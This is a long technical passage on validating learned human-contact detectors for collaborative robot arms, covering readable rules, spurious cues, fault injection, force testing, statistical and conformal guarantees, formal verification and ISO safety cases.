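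Networks have a clearer advantage when the evidence is spread over many readings or sensors. For example, Jaszczuk and colleagues' network with a camera view recognised vertical pushes on a loaded arm far better than a force threshold did. The 23 rules that Jafarian and colleagues extracted were much less precise than the forest they came from.

Results from other fields are mixed too. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a readable additive model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that the high accuracy reported in its field came from two features recorded after diagnosis. Without them, a readable model did as well as the complex ones.

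Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should at least report how accurate a readable model would be. Making this comparison is also good practice in the lab. If the network is several percentage points more accurate, the engineer should check whether it has learned more about contact or is exploiting a data leak in the recordings.

### Find a false cue before deployment

A detector trained on Zhang and colleagues' hammer-blow recordings might learn to recognise the hammer's vibration, and testing it on recordings made with the same hammer wouldn't reveal the fault.

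Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, show how completely a network can fail in this way. They trained four small networks to decide which radiotherapy requests a physicist should examine. In the training data, one of the four reasons for referral always occurred with another. The networks correctly handled every other kind of request in the main test set but missed every request in which that reason occurred alone.

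A reviewer who can read the rule may notice such a fault. Suppose training produced the rule "report a collision if more than 20% of the signal's energy is above 40 hertz". In ISO's two-mass model, the example arm's force on a chest peaks after 33 milliseconds and ends after about 66. A pulse that long and smooth has well under 1% of its energy above 40 hertz, so the reviewer can work out, without testing on a person, that the rule would miss the collision.

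Post-hoc explanations sometimes reveal false cues too. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to the training data of a program that recognises emotions in speech. The explanations pointed to the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Rudin concedes that an explanation would also have revealed that one network had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images.

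Someone still has to recognise that the cue is false. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) gave people explanations of models that relied on a planted cue. When participants didn't know about the cue, none of the explanation methods led them to conclusively reject the faulty models.

Better recordings can prevent the problem. A checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises researchers to vary possible false cues within every class and to test how the model responds when they change. The engineer could stage some collisions with a padded dummy arm and make some guiding pushes with the hammer. If the detector classifies a gentle push with the hammer as a collision, it has failed the test, and the engineer can see this without reading its rule.

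### Trace a requirement and check the whole range

An engineer can connect a readable threshold to the requirement behind it. Take a rule that stops the arm when the pressing force is too high. The force on a trapped hand keeps rising while the signal is processed and the arm brakes, so the highest safe threshold is:

threshold = *F*limit − *k* · *v* · (*T*/2 + signal delay)

The threshold is 50 newtons, given the bench's limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, a speed of 10 millimetres per second, a braking time of 200 milliseconds and a signal delay of 20 milliseconds.

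If a new standard lowered the hand limit to 120 newtons, the threshold would fall to 30 newtons. The arm would then stop during normal insertions, since the snap in the earlier example reached 45 newtons. The engineer could use the formula to fix this by slowing the arm to 5 millimetres per second, where the threshold could be 75 newtons. A network that recognises trapped hands has no such number to adjust, so the engineer would have to test it again and perhaps retrain it.

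This works only if the number represents something physical, unlike the limits in the learned temporal-logic formula that Siu and colleagues quoted.

A reviewer can also check a small rule over its whole input range. For the invented linear rule that tells collisions from guiding pushes, setting the score to zero gives the boundary between the two, in newtons per second:

force rise = 800 · (1 − share of energy above 10 Hz)

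If 5% of a trapped hand's signal energy is above 10 hertz, the rule detects a collision only when the force rises faster than 760 newtons per second. At the stiffness of a hand, the robot would have to press faster than 10.1 millimetres per second to reach that rate. The highest recommended insertion speed is 10 millimetres per second, so the rule would mistake a trapped hand for a guiding push at every speed up to that limit. An earlier check of a single case at 5 millimetres per second revealed only part of this fault.

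Like a readable rule, a small neural network can be checked exhaustively. Nusrat and Nusrat point out that software can prove whether a network as small as theirs, with 433 parameters, meets an exact specification. However, the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network, and the bench has no exact specification of a trapped hand in terms of joint torques. A complete check shows how a detector responds to every signal, but engineers still need experiments or a good physical model to find out which signals a hand produces.

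### Reconstruct an incident and review a change

Suppose a worker pulls a finger free and the gripper drops a part, as the original "part is seated" rule would allow. An investigator can compare the logged force with each condition of the rule to see why the gripper opened.

The investigator can replay the signals through a network and reproduce the wrong answer, but the replay doesn't show what caused the error. Changing one signal at a time may help, but like other post-hoc explanations, it can mislead.

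Investigators can often find the stage that failed without reading the model inside it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception system misclassified the situation, and its planner then pulled the car over instead of keeping it still. At the bench, a log of what each program passed to the next would similarly show that the detector mistook a hand for a seated part, but not why.

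Readable rules also make changes easier to review. Jafarian and colleagues store their rules in a text file, one per line, so engineers can compare versions. If a technician raises the force threshold from 50 to 60 newtons, the reviewer sees one changed number and can calculate how much the change delays detection of a trapped hand.

Nusrat and Nusrat repaired their networks by retraining, which changed at least 378 of the 433 parameters. They also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, edit the weights directly, and its successful repairs changed a median of three parameters.

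Even a small change can be dangerous, so every change needs a new test. One of the language model's edits changed a single parameter and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong. Some of its repairs used weights so large that they failed in lower-precision arithmetic, and the networks then missed every request that needed a physicist.

Retraining can also completely change a readable rule. Rudin notes that a small change in the data may produce a very different model with the same accuracy, which would make it useless to compare the old and new rules line by line. One solution is to keep the conditions fixed and let training adjust only the thresholds.

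### Who finds planted faults

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether engineers find more faults in a contact detector when they can read its rule. The closest evidence comes from work in which language models and scripts audited medical models.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained two readable and two opaque kinds of model on records of stroke patients. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies: a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an abrupt jump in predicted risk. They mixed these copies with eight clean models.

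The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could request predictions but couldn't look inside any model. It examined each of the 24 models three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same logistic regression, a readable model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found the flaw in every model.

These results weaken the claim that reviewers need a readable model to find faults. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), also weakens it. GPT-6 Astra, when given a calculation tool, found the planted relationship in all 39 runs on small networks, and it did as well with predictions alone as with access to the weights.

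The auditor also reported many minor problems, listing at least one in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that a program could check failed the study's test, mostly because the problem was real but small. The instructions also named the three kinds of flaw to look for, so the study doesn't show how well the auditor would find an unexpected one.

Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights and no tools. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but cleared only two of five healthy ones without being forced to answer. Testing each network against the written protocol on about 400,000 requests was much more reliable. It separated every flawed network from the healthy ones and took 0.4 seconds for all 21.

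The bench has no equivalent of that test, because no program can supply the right answer for every possible signal, and nobody can stage 400,000 contacts. An auditor could feed the detector artificial signals, such as the steady rise in force on a trapped hand, and would probably find the fault in the linear rule. But the signals would have to be realistic, and someone would have to think of testing a trapped hand. Reading the rule can suggest which signals to try.

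### Objections to relying on readability

A reviewer can understand every term in a rule without knowing whether the rule misses one trapped hand in ten or one in a thousand. The bench's requirements are rates, which only trials can establish. But reading the rule helps the engineer judge which situations a measured rate covers. For example, the 40-hertz rule might detect all 300 hammer blows in a trial and still miss every collision with a chest.

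A readable rule can also fail because its signals are poor. "Stop if the force at the wrist exceeds 50 newtons" is clear, but a wrist sensor doesn't register the forearm hitting someone's shoulder. Readability helps here because the rule specifies the sensor, so a reviewer who knows the arm will see the gap. It helps less when an event can be detected only by combining signals, as with a push on a loaded arm. A network may be safer in such cases.

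Seeing how a model works may even make people worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. In the first three, the model was a linear formula with either two or eight features, and people saw either the whole formula or only its prediction. The fourth used only the two-feature formula. Since the predictions were the same, any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

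The crucial case was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing at least as large a difference by chance if the formula's visibility had no effect:

| Experiment | People | Setting | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected the mistake less (*p* = 0.003) |
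| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | People corrected it less (*p* < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first made their own estimate | No clear difference (*p* = 0.847) |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | New York prices | People corrected it less (*p* < 0.001) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No clear difference (*p* = 0.996) |

The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. But people who saw the two-feature version of the formula were the best at predicting the model's output. The researchers had also used the visible bathroom figure to design an apartment that the model would misprice, which is the kind of fault-finding that supporters of readable models have in mind.

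The participants were laypeople judging one prediction at a time, but nobody at the bench can overrule a collision detector within 80 milliseconds. An engineer reviewing a rule before deployment is in a position more like the researchers'. But the people who checked temporal-logic rules for Siu and colleagues tended to accept bad ones, so the objection may apply to reviewers too. As a simple precaution, suggested by Experiments 3 and 4, reviewers could write down the right response to each event before they see the rule, using a list that includes unusual events such as a worker pulling a finger free.

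The last objection is that independent limits may matter more than readability. Suppose one bench has a readable detector that misses one trapped hand in 100, and nothing else limits the arm's force. A second bench has an opaque detector that misses one in ten, but a separate limit caps the arm's steady force at 100 newtons, below ISO's clamping limit of 140. The second bench is safer for this event, even though it misses more hands, because a miss on the first bench leaves the hand under the full force of the motors.

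An engineer can combine a readable detector with a force limit. The limit is a readable rule with a single number, but it doesn't stop the gripper from dropping a part on someone's foot. If there isn't time to make everything readable, the engineer should start with the limits, then move on to the decisions they don't cover, such as when to open the gripper.

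## Test the detector before people rely on it

Reading a rule can reveal faults in it, but engineers have to measure how often a detector fails on a real arm, with worn gears and unfamiliar workers. They first freeze the detector, including its thresholds and filters, because otherwise nobody would know which version passed. The tests can then follow this order:

1. Run the detector on recordings that played no part in its training, and score whole events.
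2. Stage contacts with new people, tools, speeds, payloads and robots.
3. Repeat some of these contacts with the arm cold, warm and worn.
4. Feed the detector faulty sensor signals.
5. Measure contact force and pressure on the complete robot.

The force measurement comes last because it has to be done with the final program. But volunteers shouldn't touch the arm in step 2 until a first measurement has confirmed that it stays within the force limits.

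### Score whole events

Suppose two detectors each make 200 decisions a second, one per window, and are tested on 60 collisions of 0.3 seconds each. Each collision then supplies 60 windows. The first detector recognises the first half of every collision, so it classifies 50% of the collision windows correctly and catches all 60 collisions. The second recognises 54 collisions from start to finish, so it classifies 90% of the collision windows correctly, but it leaves a person unprotected in the six collisions it misses.

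In bench tests, a collision should count as detected only if the detector reports it within 80 milliseconds after contact. An alarm that was already on before contact should count as a false alarm, not a detection. Consecutive misclassified windows that cause a single stop should count as one false alarm.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) follows most of these rules. For half of the failures, three people marked when the failure began, and the researchers averaged their times. They separately reported alarms that came before the failure began, and they included computing time in the delay. But they set no deadline, so an alarm counted even if it came at the end of a run.

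The score should also account for what happened physically. In a simulated bathing test by He and colleagues, one controller completed 102 of 140 tasks, but only 79 counted after the researchers excluded runs that involved the wrong body region or too much force.

### Change the people, the arm and the conditions

The test contacts should differ from the training contacts in every way that the real ones might:

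| What changes | Example at the bench | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Volunteers who recorded no training data | The detector has learned one person's way of pushing |
| Tool | A padded dummy arm in place of a hammer | It recognises the hammer's vibration |
| Speed | Half and full insertion speed | A slow clamp looks like a push |
| Payload | No part, a normal part, and one heavier than the program expects | Extra weight looks like contact |
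| Robot | A second arm of the same model | Calibration differs between arms |
| Temperature | The first ten minutes of a shift, and an hour later | Cold gears have more friction |
| Wear | The oldest arm in the factory | Play in the gears looks like contact |

Changing one condition at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to find. Some combinations also need testing, since the detector may fail when a cold arm holds a heavy part even if it handles either change alone. Speed needs particular attention because Song and colleagues describe an earlier contact classifier that stayed accurate at new speeds only after engineers retrained the part that estimates external torque.

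Staged events may be easier to detect than real ones. Huang and colleagues' detector caught 98.7% of the failures they provoked, but 87.8% of those that occurred on their own. An engineer can check for the same gap by running the new detector silently during ordinary work, while the existing safeguards protect the workers. Unplanned bumps will gradually accumulate in the log.

### Inject sensor faults

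An engineer can run fault tests without new collisions by replaying recorded ones and altering the signals in software. For example, the engineer can freeze the torque reading at joint 4, add an offset of 3 newton-metres or delay every message by 50 milliseconds. The arm should usually stop when a signal is bad, whether or not the recording contains a collision.

A frozen reading is especially dangerous because it can look like a normal reading from an arm that nothing is touching. When Huang and colleagues tested a camera that kept repeating old images, their detector caught the fault in nine of ten runs, after 1.7 seconds on average. They suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for simple faults like this. Real torque readings contain noise, so ten identical values in a row would reveal a frozen sensor if its resolution is fine enough to register this noise. At 1,000 readings a second,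 that would take about 10 milliseconds.

Delayed messages need a different check. If the detector normally reports a trapped hand after 60 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond delay pushes the report past the 87-millisecond limit, even though every reading is correct. Time stamps let the controller detect the delay and stop the robot.

### Measure force and pressure on the complete robot

The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 set force limits, but Sirris, a Belgian technology centre, points out that it gave no specific guidance on testing. ISO (2023) provided that guidance in ISO/PAS 5672, which is still in its first edition. It describes the measuring instruments and the test methods for pinching, crushing and impact. It doesn't cover friction, shearing or falling hazards, so engineers have to test separately for dropped parts.

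The measurement has to include the gripper and the part. ISO (2025) stresses in ISO 10218-2 that engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. ANSI, the American standards institute, also warns in its catalogue that a force-limited robot isn't safe "out of the box". The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* offers tests of the robot, tool and workpiece together.

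COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object (measurement of peak pressure)* (2021) is a public protocol for the trapped-hand case. Its instrument is a plate on a spring, with a force sensor behind the spring and a soft cover on the plate. Spring and cover together imitate the stiffness of the body part, and a thin foil on top records the peak pressure. The main steps are:

1. Fix the instrument to a support 20 times as stiff as the stiffest spring.
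2. Warm the arm up for an hour, then load the final program, gripper and part.
3. Switch off every force-reducing measure that isn't safety-rated, meaning built and assessed to the reliability standards for safety functions.
4. Run the arm into the instrument at its working speed, three times for each hazardous situation.
5. Compare the highest force in the first half-second with the brief-impact limit, and the highest force after that with the clamping limit.

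A single reading above a limit means the test is failed. The foil doesn't record when the peak pressure occurred, so the protocol uses that peak for both phases, and the stricter clamping limit determines whether the test is passed.

Under step 3, a learned detector must be off unless it has a safety rating, so the measurement shows what happens to the hand when the detector misses a contact. The engineer can then switch the detector on and repeat the test to see what it adds.

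At the bench, where the force on a trapped hand rises by 750 newtons per second until the arm brakes, the instrument should register roughly these forces:

| Protection | Highest force | Result under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports after 60 ms | 120 N | Passes |
| Detector reports after 127 ms | 170 N | Passes only if the arm backs off within half a second |
| Detector off, force cap of 100 N | 100 N | Passes |
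| Detector off, no force cap | 375 N after half a second, and rising | Fails |

The second result depends on treating the first half-second as a brief impact, even though the hand can't recoil. A stricter rule would apply the 140-newton clamping limit throughout, and 170 newtons would fail.

COVR requires a new validation after any change to the program. The hour of warm-up makes the measurements repeatable, but they then don't cover the cold robot arm that a worker works with at the start of a shift.

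### How many trials are enough

Niu and colleagues reported no misses in 516 collisions. If a detector's true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent collisions without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 516 collisions, this is 0.58%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*. The same reasoning gives the amount of testing without a single error that would support each of the bench's requirements:

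| Claim, at 95% confidence | Error-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 1 guiding push in 20 | 59 pushes |
| Misses at most 1 collision in 100 | 299 collisions |
| At most one false collision alarm in 40 hours | 120 hours |
| At most one false release in 100 hours | 300 hours, or 18,000 handovers |
| Fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours | 3 million hours |

If the detector misses one collision, supporting the claim about collisions takes 473 trials instead of 299. The engineer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get good results by luck.

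Three million hours of testing would take one bench 342 years of continuous running. Fifty benches running day and night would still need almost seven years, and the software could not change during that time. Testing alone therefore can't support a claim of this kind.

False alarms in the same study were frequent enough to estimate their rate directly. The filtered detector raised 32 in 45 minutes, or about 43 an hour. If the alarms were independent, the true rate is probably between 29 and 60 an hour.

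These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The 516 blows apparently came from one operator. Suppose six volunteers each touch the arm 100 times and the detector works well for all of them. Those 600 trials cover only six people, so at 95% confidence the detector could still work badly for up to 39% of workers. Ruling out a problem that affects one worker in 20 would take 59 volunteers.

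### Choose a threshold from recorded events

With *conformal calibration*, an engineer can choose a threshold that comes with a bound on misses, instead of choosing one and testing it afterward. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method for robotics, where examples of danger are hard to collect.

The engineer records *n* collisions that played no part in training and gives each a score, with higher values meaning stronger signs of a collision. For the bench, the score should be the detector's highest output in the first 80 milliseconds of contact, so that a late alarm counts as a miss. If the tolerable miss rate is *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where:

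*k* = the whole part of *α* · (*n* + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when the score is at or above this threshold. With 19 collisions and a tolerable miss rate of 10%, *k* is 2. If the two lowest scores are 0.31 and 0.42, the threshold is 0.42.

Suppose the new collision is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, which means that every ordering of the 20 collisions is equally likely. The detector misses the new collision only if its score is among the lowest two, which has a probability of at most 2 in 20, or 10%. This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works.

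A guarantee is useful only if *k* is at least 1, so a 1% guarantee requires at least 99 recorded collisions, and a 0.1% guarantee requires at least 999.

The conformal guarantee needs only 99 collisions, rather than the 299 in the table above, because it is weaker. It averages over all the sets of collisions that the engineer might have recorded. With 99 collisions and the threshold at the lowest score, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)⁹⁹. This gives a 37% chance that the miss rate exceeds 1% and a 5% chance that it exceeds 3%. With 299 collisions, the chance that it exceeds 1% falls to 5%, which matches the table.

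*Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) says this stronger kind of guarantee requires many more samples, a number proportional to 1/*α*². But 299 collisions are enough for a single threshold placed at the lowest score.

The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a detector that sounds all the time would never miss an event. A poor detector ends up with a very low threshold, and the engineer finds out how low by running it during ordinary work. In tests on driving data and a grasping robot, Luo and colleagues kept false alarms below 1% in many set-ups.

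**Changed conditions** invalidate the guarantee. If a worn gearbox or a new padded sleeve lowers the scores, new collisions are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones, and the true miss rate can be much higher than *α*. Retraining the detector also invalidates the guarantee, because the old scores no longer apply.

**Dependent samples** cause two problems. If one operator supplies all 999 recorded collisions, a collision with someone else isn't exchangeable with them, so the stated chance of a miss may not apply to it. Dependence among the later collisions is less serious. Each still has at most the stated chance of a miss, but the misses can cluster. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to a driver who may have one dangerous encounter in a lifetime, and much more to a company with a large fleet. It also matters to a factory that uses the same detector on 50 benches.

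### Runtime failure detectors

Recent research has mostly used conformal calibration to limit false alarms instead. It studies robots that learn tasks from human demonstrations and uses the detector to identify signs that a task is going wrong. Because failures are rare and varied, the researchers calibrate on successful runs. They take the highest score from each run and set the threshold so that the chance of a new successful run exceeding it is at most *α*.

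The detector that Huang and colleagues built for a surgical robot learns how the camera image normally changes after a given series of commands. Its score measures how unusual the actual change is. With 19 successful runs and *α* at 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 peak scores, since another successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of peaking higher than all of them.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, look for two signs together: an unfamiliar camera image, and planned actions that differ widely when the robot's program generates them several times. They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They tried several kinds of threshold, and their guarantee doesn't cover the one that gave the best overall results:

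| Detector | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, camera on the wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Römer and colleagues, best overall threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Römer and colleagues, threshold with a guarantee | 72% | 16% |

The two groups used different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank their methods, but comparisons within each study are more informative. Moving the camera from the wrist to a fixed mount halved the number of failures that Huang and colleagues detected, even though the calibration worked as intended in both cases. The calibration guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, as Römer and colleagues also point out.

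Their own 16% is well above the limits they set, which ranged from 1% to 10%. The gap may come from two departures from the theory. The test included successful runs under deliberately changed conditions, and they used the same runs to train and calibrate one of their scores.

The 2.5% in the first row is 2 false alarms in 80 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 8.7%. When Huang and colleagues trained their system four times from different random starting points, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% and the detection rate for failures averaged 93.4%. Those averages are a better guide to what another team would get.

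A 5% limit per run is also far too loose for the bench. With 60 handovers an hour, it would allow three false alarms an hour. The acceptable rate there is one false release in 6,000 handovers, and a conformal guarantee at that level needs at least 5,999 recorded handovers without an error, which would take about 100 hours to collect.

Neither method could protect a trapped hand. The wrist-camera detector took 0.98 seconds on average to report a failure, which is too slow for that but could be fast enough to detect a part slipping in the gripper before the arm reaches the fixture.

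To try to keep the detector calibrated when conditions change, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to both the training and the calibration data. The F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for one real robot program and from 0.41 to 0.54 for another. The second result is still poor, because more than half of the test runs failed and a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73.

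The bench could use the same idea by including cold starts, unusual payloads and worn arms in the calibration recordings. The threshold is then likely to work in more conditions, but the guarantee applies only if the mix of recordings resembles real use.

### When the classifier is unsure

If a contact classifier also estimates its own uncertainty, the robot can react cautiously when that uncertainty is high. *Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (Mohammad, Muscheid and colleagues, 2023) tests this on a robot whose platform is held by three jointed legs. A leg can clamp a person's hand as it folds. The robot should open the leg after clamping and retract after a collision. If the classifier confuses the two, the resulting reaction can increase the force on the person.

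Their neural network gives a probability for each kind of contact. If the higher probability doesn't exceed a threshold, the robot goes into a "zero-g" mode, in which it no longer drives against the person and can be pushed away. The researchers tested the network in joint positions that weren't in its training data:

| Contact | Wrong classifications that led to a dangerous reaction, threshold 50% | Same, threshold 99% | Correct classifications that led to zero-g mode, threshold 99% |
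|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | 15% | 3% | 28% |
| Collision | 78% | 21% | 16% |

The drawback is small, since zero-g mode is also a safe reaction to a contact that the network classified correctly. But the first two columns are shares of the errors, not of all contacts. *SafePR* (2025) reports that a similar classifier for a parallel robot correctly classified 80% of clamping cases and 85% of collision cases. If both sets of figures applied to one robot, dangerous reactions would fall from about 12% of all collisions to about 3%, which is still three times the bench's limit for missed collisions.

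The network also assigned a probability above 99% to the wrong answer in 23% of the misclassified clampings and 32% of the misclassified collisions. Engineers therefore shouldn't assume that an output of 99% means the network is right 99 times in 100.

Mohammad and colleagues had 80,000 measurements, but these came from 30 combinations of joint position and contact, with ten kinds of contact in each of three positions. The sample size for judging how the method would do in a new situation is therefore closer to 30 than to 80,000.

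At the bench, the arm could follow a guiding push only when the classifier's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise stop and back off. The threshold should be set from recorded events, for example by conformal calibration on collisions, so that its miss rate doesn't depend on the network's confidence scores being accurate.

### Check every input in a range

A formal check covers every detector input in a stated range, while tests cover only a sample. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, and finds that formal support is weak for long tasks that involve contact. A formal check is quite practical for a single small detector, though.

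A decision tree is the easiest detector to check. Suppose a tree stops the arm if the force is above 50 newtons or rises faster than 600 newtons per second, and otherwise lets it continue. The engineer requires a stop whenever the force is between 30 and 140 newtons and rises by 375 to 750 newtons per second. A program compares the readings that lead to each endpoint of the tree with these ranges. Some readings within the ranges lead to "continue", so the tree fails the requirement, and the program can output an example, such as 40 newtons rising at 400 newtons per second. A computer can check even a tree with 1,024 endpoints in almost no time.

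A neural network has no list of endpoints, but a program can calculate bounds on its output. Here is an invented network with two inputs, the force *f* in hundreds of newtons and its rate of rise *r* in thousands of newtons per second:

*a* = max(0, 2*f* + *r* − 1)

*b* = max(0, *f* − *r* + 0.2)

score = *a* − *b*

The network raises an alarm if the score is above 0.2. The engineer wants to prove that it does so for every force from 40 to 70 newtons that rises by 600 to 800 newtons per second. The program finds the lowest possible *a* and the highest possible *b*, then subtracts:

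| Force range | Lowest *a* | Highest *b* | Score is at least | Alarm proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–70 N | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | No |
| 40–55 N | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 55–70 N | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes |

The first attempt fails because it combines the lowest *a*, which occurs at 40 newtons, with the highest *b*, which occurs at 70. No real input has both forces at once. Splitting the range removes most of this slack, and the two halves together prove the requirement.

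Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each unit like *a* or *b* can be zero or positive, so 50 units have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Verification programs reduce the work by ruling out many combinations at once.

For a detector that reads hundreds of numbers, engineers usually prove something narrower. They might prove that it would still report one recorded collision if every torque reading were wrong by up to 0.5 newton-metres. This is good evidence that the detector can tolerate sensor noise, but it doesn't cover collisions in which the torque changes differently over time, such as a slower squeeze.

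A proof covers only the range the engineer chose. If the arm presses at half speed, the force on a trapped hand rises by only 375 newtons per second, which is outside the example's range. The small network then gives no alarm at 40 newtons, even though the proof is correct. The proof also doesn't show whether the sensors register the force or whether the alarm reaches the brakes in time.

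## Write the safety case

Test results, proofs and a readable rule each support part of the claim that people can work safely beside the arm. A safety case joins them into one argument, with a top claim, the assumptions behind it and evidence for each step. The engineer should first decide whether anyone's safety will depend on the learned detector, because how much the safety case has to prove depends on that choice.

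### Choose the detector's role

In one design, the detector is the safety function. When a hand gets caught in the fixture, the arm stops only if the detector reports it, so the engineer has to prove that the detector almost never misses a hand.

In the other design, the detector works within independent limits on speed, force and power, such as a cap that keeps the arm's steady force below 100 newtons. The detector shortens the contact and lets the arm respond sensibly to pushes and handovers, but the safety case depends mostly on the cap, which is simple enough to verify with established methods.

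ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), treats the two designs as separate cases. Beckers's *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz* (2025) recommends a form of the second design to German employers, namely assistance functions that make no formal contribution to reducing risk. Beckers argues that a rigorous safety proof for AI is currently difficult because there are no rules for one and the tests are very complex. *Safe machines* (2021) gives the more basic reason that training data cover only some of the inputs a detector could receive.

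The limits must be independent of the detector. If the force limit relies on the same torque sensor as the detector, one frozen sensor can disable both. The force limit needs its own sensor or a cross-checked signal, and it must be able to stop the arm regardless of the detector's output.

Every dangerous output also needs its own limit. For a gripper that might open too early, the bench could check the part's position and let the gripper open only when the part is just above a padded tray or seated in the fixture.

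### What a performance level demands

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of a machine's controls, grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously:

| Performance level (PL) | Dangerous failures per hour | Fewer than one in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
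| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

The standard's risk graph gives the performance level (PL) that a function needs, based on whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. A two-kilogram part that falls on a foot might break a bone. The bench makes 60 handovers an hour, and a fall of one metre takes less than half a second, so the worker has little chance to move. The function therefore needs PL e, because the possible injury is serious, exposure is frequent and the harm is hard to avoid. If the worst outcome were a bruise, the function would need PL c.

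The detector's targets fall well short of these levels. The bench allows one false release in 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the upper limit for PL d and 100 times the limit for PL a. The target rate for undetected trapped hands is lower because hands are rarely trapped. At one in 100,000 hours, it is on the border between PL a and PL b. To reach PL d, the detector would have to miss fewer than one in 1,000 trapped hands.

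The comparison is rough because the hourly figures in ISO 13849-1 mainly describe hardware failures. Engineers calculate them from the structure of the circuit, the expected life of its parts, the share of faults that its self-tests find, and the chance that one cause disables several parts. For software mistakes, the standard relies on a disciplined process of specification, review and testing. A reviewer can follow that process for a force cap, but there is little to review in a network's weights.

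Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. In a Category 3 structure, no single fault may disable the safety function, so designers usually build two channels. Running the same network on two computers protects against the failure of one computer, but if the network mistakes contact with a hand for a tight fit, both channels will make the same mistake.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set PL d with a Category 3 structure as the general default for a robot's safety functions, unless a risk assessment justified something else. The 2025 edition makes the requirements more explicit and ties them to new classes of robot. PL d remains a sensible level to plan for with a seven-joint arm that can hurt someone, but the integrator still has to assess the whole application, not just the arm.

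Manufacturers can get advanced sensing certified at this level. Mantis Robotics announced in *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) that SGS Fimko, a Finnish certifier, had approved its fast, fenceless arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The company says the arm has 47 safety functions and that all its safety features are rated PL d. The arm senses objects at a distance and adjusts its speed, which is a different function from recognising a contact by its force signal. The company credits "Physical AI" but doesn't say whether any certified function uses machine learning.

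No manufacturer appears to have announced a certificate for learned contact detection as a safety function. A buyer who is told of such a certificate should ask for the list of functions it covers, because a certified arm can run an uncertified detector within its certified force limits.

### Define a safe exit for each phase

A detector's test results apply only to the range of conditions tested. The controller should therefore check that the payload, speed, gearbox temperature and software version are all within that range, and stop relying on the detector if any of them isn't. Checking each condition separately can miss an unusual combination, such as a cold arm with a heavy part, so the engineer can also measure how unusual the whole signal is, as the anomaly detectors do.

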